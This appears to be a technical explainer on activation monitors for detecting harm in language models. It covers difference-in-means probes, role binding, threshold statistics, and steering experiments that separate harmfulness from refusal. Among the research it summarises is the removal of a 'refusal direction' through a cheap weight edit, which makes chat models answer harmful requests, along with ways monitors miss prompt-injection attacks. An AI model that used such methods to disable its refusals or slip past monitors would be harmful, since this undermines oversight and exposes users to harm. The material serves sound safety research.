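# Detecting harm in language model activations: composing who does what to whom, or reading a single harmfulness direction

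## Two ways to read harm from a model's activations

An activation monitor is a program that checks for signs of harm in the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. It can replace or supplement a check of the text itself. There are two broad ways to build one. A single-direction detector reduces those numbers to one harmfulness score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A role-based detector is designed to identify who is doing what to whom and judge harm from that.

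*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) compares the sentences "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model". Both contain the same concepts (model, user, plan, deceive), but the roles differ. An operator would probably want to stop a deceptive AI system at once, whereas a deceptive user may be attempting a clumsy jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the model's safety training) or playing a game. To distinguish the two sentences, a monitor needs role binding, which assigns particular entities to the roles of agent (who performs the action) and patient (who undergoes it).

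### What there is to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update for token *t* at layer *l* as

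h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

where attention brings in information from earlier tokens and the MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. The value of h at a given layer is the token's activation there. These vectors are long: a mid-sized open model with 13 billion parameters may have 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per token at each of them.

The activation on each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation on the third word of a request cannot reflect the tenth. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) points out that a representation of the whole request therefore exists only from the last token of the user's instruction onwards. That token is followed by a few template tokens, the same for every request, which close the user's turn and open the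 model's. The model computes the first word of its reply from the activation on the last template token. A monitor can therefore read the activation at the end of the instruction or just before the reply begins. The choice matters because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness shows up mainly at the end of the instruction and the decision to refuse mainly at the end of the template.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) gives the usual reason for monitoring activations as well as text, which is the hope that a model may encode something about its own behaviour or objectives that it never puts into words. The same paper notes that recent studies found no consistent improvement from activations over text-only baselines. There is also a limit to what activations can add, which Gao (2026) states as a proposition in *From Probe Scores to Alarm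 Policies*. An activation is a fixed function of the model's input, so someone with the entire input and unlimited skill at interpreting it would lose nothing by ignoring the activation. The advantage of activations is that the model computes them anyway when it processes the request, so a monitor can use them with almost no extra computation, before the reply starts.

### One direction, one score

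A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. The simplest useful probe for harm uses a method called difference in means. We collect activations for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, all at the same layer and token position, and average each set. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the harmfulness direction, which points from "typical harmless" to "typical harmful". To score a new request, we project its activation onto this direction, which measures how far along it the activation lies. We flag the request if the score passes a threshold.

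A small example with invented numbers shows how to compute a harmfulness direction, using two dimensions instead of several thousand. Three harmful requests have activations (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 7), and three harmless ones have (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8). Each request's score is the projection of its activation onto this direction, calculated by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The harmful requests score 7.2, 7.0 and 9.2, and the harmless ones score 2.2, 3.6 and 2.6. A natural threshold is 5.3, halfway between the two average scores (7.8 and 2.8). A new request with activation (3, 5) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8, which is above the threshold, so the monitor flags it.

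But (7, 2) also scores 5.8. The monitor cannot distinguish the two activations, even though they are far apart, because projection discards everything at right angles to the arrow.

The method needs little data. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fits a direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, tries every layer, and keeps the layer that best separates another 50 of each. Zhao and colleagues use a similar method to classify requests. They measure the angle between a new activation and each of the two averages, then assign the request to the closer one. This amounts to setting a threshold of zero on the difference between the two similarities, and they acknowledge that zero may not be the best value.

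One might expect a cleverer fitting method to do better than subtracting two averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked at this for true and false statements and explain why it need not. Suppose the data also vary in some other feature, unrelated to truth, whose direction is not quite at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier, tilts its direction to avoid the interference. The difference in means does not tilt, since the unrelated feature averages out. In their experiments it classified about as well as the alternatives and picked out directions with more causal influence on the model's answers. (For new data of the same kind as the training data they add a correction, which multiplies by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix.)

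If something besides harm differs between the two sets, the averages will reflect that difference too. In Llorente-Saguer's data, the harmful requests all ended in a full stop and the everyday instructions mostly did not, so a classifier using only punctuation could have separated them almost perfectly. He stripped the final punctuation before fitting anything, but some confounds are harder to spot.

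A model also doesn't have just one harmfulness direction; the direction found depends on the method used to find it. Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from the largest value of each coordinate across all the tokens of a request, and another from the final template token. At the same layer, the two were about 73 degrees apart, close to a right angle, yet both separated harmful from harmless requests well.

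*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares a linear probe with probes that have curved boundaries and with sets of probes that flag harm if any one of them fires. These more elaborate probes can fit the boundary between harmful and harmless activations more closely, but they still output only "harmful" or "not harmful", without identifying who did what.

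### Parts first, judgment afterwards

A role-based detector would first find the entities and the action, then bind the entities to their roles, and finally apply a rule. The best template for the first two steps comes from work unrelated to harm. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) aims to recover simple facts from a model's activations. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", the probes should output LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

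To find the values mentioned in a text, the method trains one probe for each category, such as names or countries. The probe has a separate direction for every value in its category ("Laos", "Peru" and so on), computed much like a difference in means. At each token it picks the value whose direction best matches the activation, or returns nothing if no match is strong enough. At this point the monitor has detected Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru, but not which person lives in which country.

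To match countries with names, Feng and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that activations have a component, separate from the one for word meaning, that is similar for tokens that belong together. They use it to compute a binding similarity between each country and each name, attach each country to the name with the highest similarity, and output the pair as a proposition.

They stop there because the goal is to extract facts rather than raise alarms. A harm monitor would also need a rule for when to raise one. In the deception example, the probes would have to detect "model", "user" and "deceive", and the binding step would have to produce deceive(agent: model, patient: user). The rule would then alert the operator whenever the agent of "deceive" is the model and the patient is the user. If the roles were swapped, that rule would not trigger, but a different one might.

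The deception example is harder than the facts in Feng and colleagues' data. In those facts, a country can only be where somebody lives and an occupation can only be what somebody does, so once the monitor has linked Alice with Laos, the relation between them is settled. With "deceive", the model and the user are both linked to the act, and either could be the deceiver or the deceived, so the monitor must also work out which is which. Feng and colleagues mention this kind of role binding as future research, so the role-based detector is still partly a proposal. It also has more points of failure than a single score. If each of three steps were independently right 95% of the time, all three would be right about 86% of the time.

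### Three levels of structure

People use "compositional" to mean several different things here, which causes much confusion. It helps to ask what information a monitor has when it makes its decision.

| What the monitor has | "The model plans to deceive the user" | "The user plans to deceive the model" |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of concepts | model, user, plan, deceive | model, user, plan, deceive |
| Boolean rule over concepts, e.g. "deceive AND user" | true | true |
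| Proposition with bound roles | deceive(agent: model, patient: user) | deceive(agent: user, patient: model) |

A bag of concepts lists which concepts are present. Boolean rules combine them with AND, OR and NOT, so a monitor can, for example, react only when talk of payments and threats appear together. But a rule's output depends only on the list, so if two sentences produce the same list, every possible Boolean rule gives the same answer for both. Telling the two deceptions apart requires a proposition with bound roles.

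A system can therefore be compositional and still not identify who did what to whom. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) describes such a monitor, which applies Boolean rules to detected concepts such as "making a threat". A designer can include roles by training a detector for "the model deceives the user" as a single concept. This works for a handful of cases, but covering every combination of ten kinds of actor, twenty actions and ten kinds of target would take 2,000 such detectors. Forty detectors for the individual parts, plus a reliable binding step, could cover the same combinations.

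### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Whichever design a developer picks, the monitor ends up either flagging an item or letting it pass. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers often avoid the choice of threshold by reporting AUROC, the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

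AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the harmful item's score and S⁻ is the harmless item's score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Gao points out that the formula contains no threshold. It averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use.

A high AUROC can hide a complete failure. Suppose a monitor scores ten harmful requests and a hundred harmless ones. Ninety-two of the harmless requests score below every harmful one, but the other eight, perhaps grisly questions from crime novelists, score above every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.92, which looks excellent. But if the operator can accept false alarms on only five of the hundred harmless requests, the threshold has to be set among the scores of those eight, above all ten harmful requests, and the monitor catches none of the harmful ones.

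Gao found something similar when he monitored an AI agent that had just read a tool result containing an attacker's hidden instruction, and tried to predict whether the agent would carry it out. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 successful attacks. Other thresholds, meant to give 10% false alarms, gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. Gao had planned for at least 40 successful attacks and considers the result insufficiently supported. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution, but the mismatch between ranking and alarms is hard to dismiss.

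Llorente-Saguer found a milder version of this with ordinary harmful requests. Across twelve small models, his difference-in-means direction had an average AUROC of 0.975 but caught only 71% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate. A direction he tuned to improve the ranking had an only slightly higher AUROC, 0.982, but caught 80%. A dedicated nine-billion-parameter safety classifier scored 0.94 and caught 30%.

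The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of checks. If a monitor makes ten independent checks during a harmless task, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent harmless examples to set a threshold with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 5%.

Any monitor can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall, which makes it easy to compare two monitors unfairly. Mishra and colleagues therefore match false alarms. They count the harmless requests that the model itself refuses, set the monitor's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless requests, and then compare how many harmful requests each catches.

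### Robustness, generality and interpretability

Choosing between a single score and a set of roles requires comparing their robustness as well as their detection rates on familiar data. A robust monitor keeps working when the harm stays the same but the wording or the model changes. Mishra and colleagues, for example, reword requests, add persuasive framing and wrap them in jailbreak-style text. The model may change if somebody retrains it to comply with harmful requests.

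A monitor is general to the extent that it works on harms, topics, languages and models that weren't used to build it. For example, Feng and colleagues train their probes on sentences from a fixed template and test them on short stories and Spanish translations.

Interpretability determines what a human reviewer can do with an alarm. Rozenfeld and colleagues complain that a detector may label an input as hate speech without showing which part of the text triggered the label. A score of 5.8 gives the reviewer little to check, whereas the claim "The model is deceiving the user" can be checked against the transcript. That claim may be false, and a monitor that reverses the roles will produce an equally clear sentence.

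## What a single score can and cannot express about roles

Whether a monitor can distinguish "the model deceives the user" from "the user deceives the model" depends on how the activation encodes the sentence and on what the monitor computes. For two simple kinds of encoding, a little algebra shows exactly what a single score can and cannot distinguish.

### When the activation is only a bag of concepts

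Suppose a language model has one vector for each concept and represents a sentence by adding up the vectors of the concepts in it. "The model deceives the user" then has the activation

h = v(model) + v(deceive) + v(user)

and so does "the user deceives the model", because the order of the terms makes no difference to a sum. Since both sentences have the same h, no probe can tell them apart, whether it is a single direction or a deep neural network. More training data won't help either.

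This is a form of what neuroscientists and AI researchers call the binding problem. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates it with a network that has separate units for "red", "green", "apple" and "pear". A picture of a red apple and a green pear activates all four units, and so does a picture of a green apple and a red pear. The pattern of activity therefore doesn't show which colour belongs to which fruit.

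Greff and colleagues discuss one remedy, keeping a separate slot for each object. Language models do something similar by keeping a separate vector for each token. The problem can return when a monitor reads only one vector, such as the one at the end of a request, because that vector has to represent the whole scenario.

A pure bag of concepts is a poor description of a whole language model, though. Models can usually answer questions about who did what, so they must represent the roles somewhere, and Dawlah and colleagues could read them from the residual stream.

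### When the activation is a sum of roles

A less drastic assumption is that each entity has one vector as an agent and a different one as a patient. *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* (Lalisse and Smolensky, 2021) uses this idea to model brain scans of people reading sentences such as "The cat chased the dog". It treats the brain activity as the sum of a pattern for cat-as-agent and a pattern for dog-as-patient. Swapping the animals now changes the sum, because cat-as-agent and cat-as-patient are different patterns.

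If a language model's activations work this way, then for an agent A and a patient B

h = agent(A) + patient(B)

plus a vector for the verb, which we can ignore as long as the verb stays the same. Projecting h onto a direction w gives

score = w·agent(A) + w·patient(B)

So each entity has a fixed number of points as an agent and a fixed number as a patient, and the score is the agent's points plus the patient's. This is enough to separate the two deceptions. Suppose the model has 3 points as agent and 0 as patient, and the user has 1 as agent and 2 as patient. Then "the model deceives the user" scores 5, "the user deceives the model" scores 1, and a threshold of 3 separates them.

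The trouble starts when the meaning of one role depends on who fills the other. Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a medical file. Alice may open Alice's file and Bob may open Bob's, but neither may open the other's. Write a for the points each person earns as agent and f for the points each file earns as patient. The scores of the two permitted cases add up to

[a(Alice) + f(Alice's)] + [a(Bob) + f(Bob's)]

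and the scores of the two forbidden cases add up to

[a(Alice) + f(Bob's)] + [a(Bob) + f(Alice's)]

These are the same four numbers in a different order, so the totals are equal. Suppose some threshold t separated the forbidden cases from the permitted ones. Both forbidden cases would score above t, for a total above 2t, and both permitted cases would score t or less, for a total of at most 2t. This contradicts the equal totals, so no such threshold exists. The argument does not depend on the direction w or the number of dimensions, so it covers every direction that any fitting method could produce.

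An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows the problem. Let Alice as agent be (3, 1), Bob as agent (1, 2), Alice's file (2, 0) and Bob's file (0, 4). Adding the agent and file vectors gives (5, 1) and (1, 6) for the permitted cases, and (3, 5) and (3, 2) for the forbidden ones. These four points form a parallelogram, with the permitted cases at two opposite corners and the forbidden cases at the other two. Both pairs average (3, 3.5), so difference in means gives (0, 0), which has no direction.

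Opening a file is forbidden when exactly one of "Alice is opening it" and "it is Alice's" is true, a pattern logicians call "exclusive or". Lalisse and Smolensky remark that in such a problem the average of the true cases is not a true case, which is why averaging is unsuitable. The failure would probably be harder to spot on real data. If the training set contained more examples of Bob snooping than of Alice snooping, the method would find a direction that partly means "Bob is the agent", and the monitor would give too high a harm score when Bob opened his own file.

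*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes the same four-way pattern in strings of letters. If each letter has one vector per position and a string's vector is the sum of its letters' vectors, then ax + by equals ay + bx. Smolensky concludes that these four strings cannot have linearly independent representations, so whatever vectors we choose for the letters, at least one string's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

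Many judgments about roles do not have this pattern. For example, a single score can implement the rule "flag if the attacker is the agent AND the guard is the patient" by giving one point for attacker-as-agent, one for guard-as-patient and none for anything else, with a threshold of 1.5.

| Event | Points for agent | Points for patient | Score | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker hits guard | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
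| Attacker hits wall | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Visitor hits guard | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Guard hits attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

A single direction handles this rule perfectly, including the reversal. With two possible agents and two possible patients, there are 16 ways to label the four combinations as harmful or harmless, and an additive score can reproduce 14 of them. The two exceptions are the record-access pattern and its opposite, in which people may open only each other's files. The share falls as conditions are added, to 104 out of 256 with three yes-or-no conditions, but real policies aren't random labellings, and simple AND rules are common among them. The limit matters most for ownership, consent and authorisation, where the relationship between agent and patient determines whether an act is harmful.

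### Binding by multiplication

So far we have assumed that a model has separate vectors for the user as agent and the user as patient. Smolensky proposed a way to build such vectors. Each entity (the "filler") has one vector and each role has another. They are bound by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of products called the tensor product. The sum of these grids represents the whole event.

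In a small example, the vectors are model = (1, 2), user = (3, 1), agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1). Binding the model to the agent role gives a grid with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). Binding the user to the patient role gives rows (3, −3) and (1, −1). Their sum, which represents "the model deceives the user", has rows (4, −2) and (3, 1). Swapping the roles to represent "the user deceives the model" gives rows (4, 2) and (3, −1).

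To find the agent, we multiply the grid by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role. Here that vector is (0.5, 0.5). The grid with rows (4, −2) and (3, 1) then gives (1, 2), the model's vector, and the other grid gives (3, 1), the user's vector. This operation, called unbinding, recovers the filler exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent.

A linear probe can unbind a known role, because this only takes weighted sums. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derive the weights of such a probe from a fitted tensor-product model and find that it performs about as well as a probe trained in the usual way. Dawlah and colleagues address a different problem. They want a probe that determines whether any entity, including one absent from the training data, is the agent or the patient, and they write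 that reading a role back from a tensor product requires multiplying activation dimensions together. A linear score on a filler-role product depends on the filler as well as the role, and its sign can flip from one filler to the next. A quadratic probe, which also uses products of pairs of activation dimensions, can avoid this.

Multiplication also solves the record-access problem. Let x be a linear reading of the agent, +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob, and let y be a linear reading of the file, +1 for Alice's and −1 for Bob's.

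| Who opens | Whose file | x | y | x + y | x × y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice's | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob | Bob's | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Alice | Bob's | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bob | Alice's | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The product is 1 when the access is permitted and −1 when it isn't, while the sum puts the forbidden cases between the permitted ones. A monitor could still use the sum if it had two thresholds and flagged everything between them, so the proof only rules out using a single direction with one threshold. However, a higher score would then no longer mean more harm, and difference in means would not help find the right direction.

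The simplest quadratic probes take a lot of computation. An activation with 5,120 coordinates has about 13 million distinct pairwise products, so researchers tend to sample them or restrict which ones the probe can combine.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, show how much difference multiplication can make, although they study how colours are bound to shapes in images, not how entities are bound to roles. Each image contains 18 objects, drawn from 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. They measured how much a vision model's summary vector reveals about which combinations are present, beyond what follows from the list of colours and shapes. A linear probe recovered 0.8% of that information, a quadratic probe 37.9% and a deep network 42.4%, so multiplying pairs of the vector's entries was enough to recover nearly everything the deep network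 could. A different probe, given the vectors for all parts of the image, recovered 94.1%. Much of the binding was therefore missing from the summary vector, which fits the earlier point about slots.

### What earlier layers may already have computed

One reply to the record-access proof is that the language model may have already done the multiplying, so a monitor doesn't have to. Huang and colleagues note that the objects one layer learns to represent may become features for the next. Similarly, "someone is opening another person's file" could be a combination of roles at layer 10 and a single feature at layer 20.

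It doesn't take much machinery. Attention first brings the readings x and y together on one token. The MLP at that token then needs two units, one computing x − y and the other y − x, each of which outputs zero if its result is negative. When the agent owns the file, x and y are equal and both units output 0. When the agent doesn't, one of them outputs 2. If both units add their output to the residual stream along the same vector m, the activation becomes

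h = agent(A) + patient(B) + 2m (only if the access is forbidden)

The extra term breaks the equality in the proof, so a linear score along a suitable direction can now separate the cases. Difference in means recovers the direction of m, because the role vectors cancel as before and leave 2m.

One way to test this is to collect all four combinations for many pairs of people in equal numbers, compute the difference in means at each layer, and check whether it still separates permitted from forbidden access for people outside the training set. If it does, one direction is enough for that judgment.

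Existing evidence on how language models encode sentences doesn't settle the matter. Zhang and McCoy took sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef" and tried to reproduce the activation at the full stop as a sum of subject, verb and object bindings. The sum explained over 60% of the variance in three language models and over 90% in three embedding models (built to condense a text into one vector). It is a reasonable approximation, but a harm judgment could still lie in the unexplained variance, since it could take up only 1% of the total and still separate harmful from harmless cases perfectly. However, the sentences they tested contain nothing to judge, so there is little reason to expect a harm signal in their unexplained variance.

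*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) cites four earlier studies that found linear structure in how language models bind things together. This is encouraging for reading off individual roles, but the record-access proof also assumes linear structure, so these findings don't show that a model has computed the combined judgment.

A more direct approach is to compare linear and nonlinear probes on the property of interest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does this for word identity and grammatical inflection, using a score designed to discount what a flexible probe gains from accidental patterns. In English and most of the other languages tested, the nonlinear probe had little or no advantage and was often worse, though Turkish was an exception for several model families. A linear readout is therefore usually enough for those properties, but whether it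 is enough for harm that depends on who does what to whom has to be measured separately.

Even if a model writes its judgment along one direction, the monitor still has to use that direction. A harmfulness direction fitted on requests for bomb recipes and phishing emails might be nearly at right angles to m, and then snooping in medical files would hardly change the score. A model may also have no reason to compute some judgments. If a hospital changes its access policy and the text doesn't mention the change, we can't expect the model to represent the new rule. A role-based detector could apply the rule as soon as someone wrote it down, if it recovers the roles correctly.

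### What composing detectors does to errors

Requiring several conditions to hold at once lowers recall but also reduces false alarms. Suppose a rule flags an item only when three detectors, one for each condition, all fire. Each detector has 95% recall (true-positive rate) and a 5% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. The rule's recall is then about 86%, as with the three steps of a role-based detector. On harmless items where none of the conditions holds, its false-positive rate is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. On a million such items, the rule would raise 125 false alarms, while a single detector would raise 50,000.

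But harmless items often meet some of the conditions. A crime novelist may ask about a threat and a payment without planning any extortion.

| Conditions that really hold | Chance that the AND rule fires |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0125% |
| One | 0.24% |
| Two | 4.5% |
| All three | 86% |

Suppose that 1% of a million harmless requests meet two of the conditions and the rest meet none. The 10,000 difficult requests would produce about 450 false alarms, and the other 990,000 only about 124. Harmless role reversals are among the difficult requests. If the three checks are for the entities, the action and the assignment of roles, a harmless reversal meets the first two conditions, so only the role check can correctly reject it. The false-positive rate of a role-based detector is therefore about 4.5% on the sentences that justify building it, hardly better than that of one component.

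An operator can recover recall by lowering the thresholds. For the AND rule to catch 95% of harmful items, each detector needs a recall of about 98.3%. If that raised each detector's false-positive rate from 5% to 15%, the rule's false-positive rate on easy items would rise from 0.0125% to 0.34%.

Another option is to flag an item when any two of the three detectors fire. Recall rises to 99.3%, and the false-positive rate on easy items is still only 0.7%. But this rule also flags 91% of harmless items that meet two conditions. An additive score has the same weakness if its threshold is too low, because strong evidence for two conditions can then make up for the absence of the third.

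OR rules push errors in the opposite direction. If a monitor flags an item when any of three detectors for different kinds of harm fires, the false-positive rate on harmless items is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Recall on an item with one kind of harm is about 95.5%, slightly above 95% because one of the other detectors sometimes fires by mistake. With twenty such detectors, the monitor would flag 64% of harmless items. Twenty of the three-part AND rules joined by OR would flag only about 0.25% of harmless items in which none of the rules' conditions hold. This is the main statistical advantage of composed rules for covering many kinds of harm.

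All of these figures assume independent errors, but detectors that read the same activations are unlikely to have them. An odd text format or an unfamiliar language could easily cause errors in all three at once. Suppose that 1% of harmless items trigger every detector, and that the other false alarms are independent and bring each detector's overall rate to 5%. The AND rule's false-positive rate is then about 1%, roughly 80 times what it would be if all errors were independent. If the errors coincided completely, the rule would have the same 5% false-positive rate and 95% recall as a single detector. With an OR rule, overlapping false alarms reduce the total number of harmless items flagged. The accuracy of the individual detectors therefore doesn't determine the accuracy of the rule, and a developer has to test the whole rule on realistic data, with plenty of harmless items that meet all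 but one of its conditions.

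## Steering experiments that separate harmfulness from refusal

A single-direction detector needs a direction that tracks harm, which is hard to isolate in chat models. These models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent the harm, the coming refusal or a mixture of both. The difference matters because a monitor is most useful on the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Researchers have tried to separate harmfulness from refusal by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations or removing one while the model runs, then comparing the replies.

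### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activation between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at every layer and every template token after the instruction, which gave them many candidate directions. They tested each candidate on a smaller validation set and kept the one that best switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, with little other change in the model's behaviour.

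To remove a direction r̂ of length 1 from an activation x, they subtract the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the activation (3, 5) leaves (−0.48, 0.36), whose component along that direction is 0 instead of 5.8. Arditi's team did this at every layer and every token, so that the model could represent nothing along r̂. To add the direction, they added the original difference in means, without rescaling it, to every token's activation at one layer.

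Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests and often give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. Editing the weights so that no part of the model writes along r̂ makes the removal permanent, and for a model with 70 billion parameters this took less than $5 of computing. The largest edited model in each family stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the edit had not simply broken the models.

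This direction was easy to mistake for a harmfulness direction because Arditi and colleagues computed it from harmful and harmless requests, as one would compute a harmfulness direction, and considered refusals only in the final selection. Some of the steered replies also seemed to fit that reading. When the researchers asked Gemma 7B for three health benefits of yoga and added the direction, it declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The model may have represented yoga as harmful, or it may have begun with a refusal and then given danger as the reason because that is the usual reason for refusing. Zhao and colleagues cite several later papers that equated the direction with harmfulness, including one that interpreted removing it as making the model think a request harmless.

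Arditi and colleagues mention two earlier groups who had argued that harmfulness and refusal have different representations, and there is a hint of this in their own results too. After they edited the refusal direction out of Llama 2 70B, the model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests when it ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). With its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content, the figure was only 4.4%. They suggest that the edit disabled refusal but left the model able to follow instructions. To follow this instruction, the model presumably still had to recognise which requests were harmful without using the refusal direction.

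### Requests where harm and refusal disagree

If a model refuses every harmful request in a dataset and answers every harmless one, averaging its activations cannot show whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for harmful requests that models accept and harmless ones that they refuse. They used three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2). The harmful requests came largely from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark that covers 44 classes of unsafe request, and the harmless ones came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming words in them. Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain how to "strangle options", which is a question about finance.

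The researchers chose where to look based on a test of the chat template. When they deleted the template tokens that follow the instruction, the models refused fewer of the harmful requests in AdvBench, another standard set. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. Part of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form after the instruction has ended. This evidence is only suggestive, because deleting the template also puts the model in an unfamiliar format, which could weaken refusal by itself.

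They then compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the template. At each position and each layer they averaged the activations of two ordinary groups, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. These averages are the centres of two clusters. For any other request with activation h, they calculated

s = cos(h, refused-harmful centre) − cos(h, accepted-harmless centre)

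where cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A positive s puts the request in the refused-harmful cluster. The interesting cases are the requests that had no part in defining the two clusters because harm and refusal disagree on them.

| Request | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepts it | nearer refused-harmful | nearer accepted-harmless |
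| Harmless, but the model refuses it | nearer accepted-harmless | nearer refused-harmful |

The activations therefore group mainly by harm at the end of the instruction and by the coming reply at the end of the template. The grouping by reply appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao's team also checked the neighbouring tokens and found that activations for both kinds of awkward request grouped by harm in all three models only at the last token of the instruction.

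The style of the datasets may explain some of the effect at the end of the instruction. The accepted-harmless group included XSTest questions that the models had answered, so a refused XSTest question might lie near that group's centre just because it reads like the others. But the same resemblance should also pull the question towards the harmless centre at the end of the template, where it was closer to the other group's centre.

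To compare harm and refusal for individual requests, Zhao and colleagues averaged s over all L layers:

Δ(harm) = (1/L) Σ s(l), measured at the last token of the instruction

Δ(refuse) = (1/L) Σ s(l), measured at the last token of the template

For the refusal score, the two centres are those of refused and accepted requests. In a hypothetical model with four layers, values of 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.00 would average to a score of 0.10. The researchers call these scores the model's "belief" of harmfulness and of refusal. "Belief" is a strong word for an average of geometric comparisons, and the average weights early and late layers equally, but the scores let one plot harmfulness against refusal.

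In Llama 2, the two scores rose and fell together on ordinary requests. Harmless requests that the model refused had clearly low harm scores. Many harmful requests that it accepted had positive harm scores, which a monitor needs, but some did not, so the model had apparently failed to detect the harm in them. Zhao's team built a detector called Latent Guard from the harm score.

### Two vectors that both cause refusal

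The clusters show only that harm and refusal are correlated with different activations. Zhao and colleagues turned these activations into steering vectors to test whether they affect the model's behaviour. Their harmfulness direction is the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the instruction, and their refusal direction is the difference between the centres of the refused and accepted clusters at the end of the template.

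Steering with either direction made models refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%, each at its most effective layer. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction. Zhao's team suspect that a model's estimate of harm influences whether it refuses, but that the estimate alone isn't always enough to cause a refusal.

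The two directions were also nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.1 (about 84 degrees) on Llama 2. The activations of requests that the model refused had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of requests it accepted had −0.14. These last two figures give only a rough sense of scale, because they compare activations with a direction rather than two directions with each other.

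A small cosine doesn't prove that two vectors do different things, because even directions at right angles can affect the same later computation. Since both vectors produced refusals, they might still have been two ways of triggering one mechanism.

### The reply-inversion task

The inversion task separates these possibilities by changing the question so that a model that recognises harm has to answer yes. The prompt describes what the user wants and then asks whether the request could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer is "No" for a question about how to kill the lights in a room and "Certainly" for a request to build a bomb.

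In an ordinary conversation, perceiving harm and producing refusal words usually go together. Here they conflict, because the correct answer for a harmful request is "Certainly", which resembles the start of a helpful answer, and the correct answer for a harmless one is "No", which resembles the start of a refusal. Two hypotheses about a steering vector that make the same prediction for an ordinary harmless request therefore make different predictions in this task.

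| What adding the vector does | Reply to an ordinary harmless request | Answer to the inversion question |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the request seem more harmful | refusal | "Certainly" |
| Only makes refusal words more likely | refusal | "No" |

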